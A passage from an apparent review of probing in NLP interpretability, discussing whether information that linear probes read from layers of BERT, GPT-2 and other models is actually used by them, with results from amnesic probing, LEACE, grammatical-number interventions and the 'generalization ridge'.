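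Conditioning on layer 0 could plausibly affect one of the main findings of Waldis and colleagues. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT had a mean winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for decoders such as GPT-2. They suggest that decoders do worse because they read from left to right and can't use the words that follow. As evidence, they show that part-of-speech probes on decoders are less accurate even for very common words such as "the", and that this is also true of Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters.

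But "the" is almost always a determiner, so a probe hardly needs context to label it. When a probe gets it wrong, the cause is more likely to be missing information about the word's identity than about the rest of the sentence. Supplying layer 0 would restore the word's identity and might narrow the gap between the two kinds of model. Using the last layer may make the problem worse, since word identity is often harder to extract there than from earlier layers. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer shows only part of what a model represents. Their ranking is therefore best read as a comparison of what linear probes can extract from last layers, which may differ from a ranking of what the models represent anywhere in the network.

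## Does the layer a metric picks matter to the model's behaviour?

A probe score, with or without a baseline, measures what a probe can extract from a layer. None of the six metrics measures whether the model uses that information to make predictions. The local metrics count only what a layer adds, but they too measure how much the layer helps a probe. If layer 3 made a word's part of speech readable and no later layer used it, LCP at layer 3 would be just as high as if every prediction depended on that information.

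### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks represent properties that their task doesn't require. They trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs where both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help a model choose an answer if it never varies. They trained the same kind of encoder on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both versions for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. For an encoder that averages the outputs of an LSTM, probe accuracy in per cent was:

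| Property | Property varies in training | Property is constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Guessing would score 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the encoders started with. With random starting embeddings, accuracy on tense was only about 63%, but whether tense varied in training again made little difference.

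The filtering probably left in some present-tense sentences, because the rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic experiment. They trained an encoder to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. These encoders produce one vector per sentence, so the study doesn't rank layers, but it is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information.

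### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test is to remove a property from a model's representations and see whether its predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction *w*, this replaces each vector *h* with h − (w·h / w·w) w.
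3. Repeat with new probes until they do barely better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors through the rest of BERT and measure how often it predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy was 94% before any removal. Removing properties from the last layer gave these results, in per cent:

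| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

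A probe can read phrase boundaries well above the level of guessing, but removing them did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance. This is weak evidence because, with only six properties, the data are also compatible with a fairly strong correlation in either direction. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that probe accuracy does not show how much a property matters to the model.

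They then removed properties from each layer in turn. When the words were visible, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where word accuracy was 41 points lower than with random removal. Yet probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, and in the BERT models that Kunz and Kuhlmann tested, most of the gains came in the first three layers. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the word's part of speech accurately only near the top.

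Removing part of speech may do more damage near the top of BERT because fewer layers remain to repair it, so the damage at layer 11 doesn't necessarily mean that BERT uses part of speech most there. When Elazar and colleagues removed it from one of the first seven layers, with no input words masked, later layers largely recovered it, and probes on those layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points.

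The removal method is also crude. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Word accuracy in per cent, with the random control after the slash, was:

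| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For dependency labels, the method applied 779 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, so it also destroyed other information. The gentler methods show that BERT does use all three properties, but much less than the first results suggested. For coarse part of speech, targeted removal did more damage than random removal with every method, so BERT probably uses it, as the layer-by-layer results suggest, but may well use it less than they suggest.

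### Used information that every metric would miss

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, compared the V-information about number in each layer of BERT with the model's use of that information. BERT had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a hidden verb, as in "The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies". The correct choice depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

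A linear probe could recover nearly all the information about a noun's number at every layer, including layer 0. Removing this information from the subject made BERT worse at choosing the verb when it was removed at layers up to 8, but not at higher layers. The global and local amounts would all be close to zero here, because later layers could add almost nothing to layer 0, and the EMI shares would mostly reflect noise. A metric that measures gains can therefore miss information that the model uses at many layers.

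At the position of the hidden verb, V-information about grammatical number started at zero and was nearly complete by the middle layers, but removing the number information at that position did harm only after layer 9. When it was removed earlier, later layers could presumably recover it from the rest of the sentence. The probe results therefore indicate when the information arrives, which is before the point where BERT can no longer replace it if it is removed.

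Lasri and colleagues used the original removal method, but they also checked whether it damaged the model more generally. Removing the directions that encode verb number from the subject noun's representation did little harm, and the reverse did little harm too. This makes it unlikely that the method just caused general damage, and suggests that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

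They also argue that a property must be extractable for a model to use it. This is true of an unrestricted probe but not of a linear one, because the model's later layers can do things that a linear probe can't. Huang and Chang (2025) give a possible example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer that counts shapes in simple images. They replaced an object's vector with the same object's vector from an image with a different total. In the middle layers, this could change the model's count from 1 to 2, even though linear probes recovered the total poorly from such vectors. Partial information about the total may be enough to change the model's answer even if a probe can't recover the exact number from it.

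In the final layers, probes on the object vectors were more than 90% accurate, but replacing the vectors had no effect. This is partly because this kind of model normally computes its answer from the vector of one special token, so the other vectors can't affect the answer after the last layer.

### Readable and used information in newer models

The gap also appears in models larger than BERT. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), linear probes trained on navigation problems and logical expressions reached 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, so their accuracy couldn't rank the layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly readable in four models, but in one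 of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions encoding these relations often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

Even at a layer the model uses, the probe may rely on different information from the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a vector as a weighted sum of learned directions called features. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller when they averaged over five resamples of the data, at 10.5% for the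 shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only ones. The probe's direction is therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, though much better than chance.

### Is unused information worth measuring?

Hewitt accepts that probing doesn't show what information a network uses, but argues that extractable information still matters because developers adapt networks to new tasks or build them into larger systems. They may never use the original predictions. In those cases, the information that can be extracted from BERT's layers matters more than the information BERT uses to predict a hidden word. Ravichander and colleagues agree that probing is informative when people reuse representations for another purpose.

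Hewitt's argument is a good defence of probing when the reuse resembles the probe, for example when a developer trains a linear classifier on a fixed layer. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, which changes the layers. According to Elazar and colleagues, a 2020 study by Alex Tamkin and others found no correlation between probe scores and how well models transferred to new tasks when fine-tuned. The argument also can't support claims about how the original network works, such as that BERT handles tasks in the order of a traditional pipeline. Those claims need evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds, and Hewitt does not argue otherwise.

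### Does the timing of syntax affect grammar?

*Derivational Probing* tries to connect probe results to behaviour without intervening in the model. It studies when BERT-base and BERT-large build different parts of a sentence's structure. In "The concert caused a major stir", the overall structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", and the small phrases are "The concert" and "a major stir".

The method combines the expected layer with a structural probe, which builds on Hewitt and Manning's idea that distances between transformed word vectors can match distances in the syntax tree. With a learned matrix *A*, the distance between words *i* and *j* is:

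distance(i, j) = ‖A mᵢ − A mⱼ‖

Here *m* is a word's mixed vector from the expected-layer method. An algorithm then connects the words into a tree using the shortest distances. The score is the share of correct links, regardless of direction. The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 of them for training, and calculated an expected layer for each part of the structure.

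In both models and all four sentence types, the overall structure had a later expected layer than any of the small phrases. The study concludes that BERT builds sentences from the bottom up, but in GPT-2 the expected layers were close together, which suggests that the parts form in parallel. The study doesn't compare links of equal length, and links to the main verb often span more words than links inside a phrase, so Slobodkin and colleagues' finding about context length could also explain the BERT result.

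The study next tested subject–verb agreement on 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 pairs, and BERT-large in 983. Compared with the successes, the overall structure in the failures tended to form earlier in BERT-base but later in BERT-large. The study infers that there is an optimal time to form this structure, and that forming it too early or too late leads to errors.

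This is a lot to conclude from 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, especially as the two models show opposite patterns. The error bars show variation across five random seeds for the probes, not across sentences. Both failures illustrated in the study end in "behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", so particular words may have caused both the errors and the unusual timing. Without an intervention that changes the timing, the correlation can't show that timing affects agreement. Still, the illustrated successes are suggestive, because the subject and verb moved close together around layer 5, and Lasri and colleagues, by intervening on BERT-base, located the transfer of number from subject to verb between layers 3 and 8.

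### The "generalization ridge"

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, combine a measure of information with an intervention on the layers. They studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured predictive information, meaning how much a layer's vector for the last token reveals about the correct next token. They did not train probes. For *N* examples, they put the similarity of every pair of vectors into an *N* × *N* matrix *G*:

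Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / 2)

They scaled *G* so that its diagonal adds up to 1 and defined its entropy as H = −tr(G log G), where tr is the sum of the diagonal. They did the same for the embeddings of the correct next tokens, and for the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices. The estimated information is the sum of the first two entropies minus the third. Roughly, it is high when examples with similar vectors also have similar correct answers.

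In fine-tuned models, this estimate rose through the network, peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell. Chang and colleagues call the peak the generalization ridge. They argue that the layers around it hold knowledge that transfers to new data, while the last layers memorise the training data. In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to continue number sequences that wrap around at 13, and they tested it on sequences that wrap around at other numbers. They also measured accuracy when the model had to answer straight after a given layer:

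| Layer | Predictive information | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 (%) | Accuracy, wrapping elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2 | 52.7 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2 | 50.0 |

Accuracy on the new sequences peaks at layer 10 but falls by only 7 points afterwards, while predictive information falls by 93%. The estimate of predictive information evidently misses most of what the model's output layer can extract from layer 12. Layer 8 is puzzling too, because a layer that had learned a general rule should also handle sequences that wrap at 13.

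The intervention bears more directly on use. Chang and colleagues multiplied what each layer adds to the running vector by a scaling factor β:

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + βₗ × block(zₗ₋₁)

They froze the model's weights and trained only these factors, starting from 1. In one run they used data like the model's training data, and in another they used shifted data. The last layers received relatively lower factors on the shifted data, and intermediate layers received higher ones. Accuracy before and after training on the shifted data, in per cent, was:

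| Model | Shifted data, before | Shifted data, after | Original data, before | Original data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 39.3 | 65.4 | 100.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 28.7 | 32.7 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2 | 14.9 | 98.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 21.1 | 95.0 | 67.6 |

This is causal evidence that changing the balance between layers affects how well a model performs on new data. It doesn't show that an unmodified model relies more on its intermediate layers when the data shifts, because the factors had to be trained on the shifted data first. Memorisation is one possible explanation for the result. Another is that turning down the last layers simply stopped Qwen and Llama from answering with letters. Both models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, but the correct answers in the shifted data were family relationships such as "grandmother".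 Since all the factors changed together, the experiment also can't show whether the layer with the most predictive information matters most.
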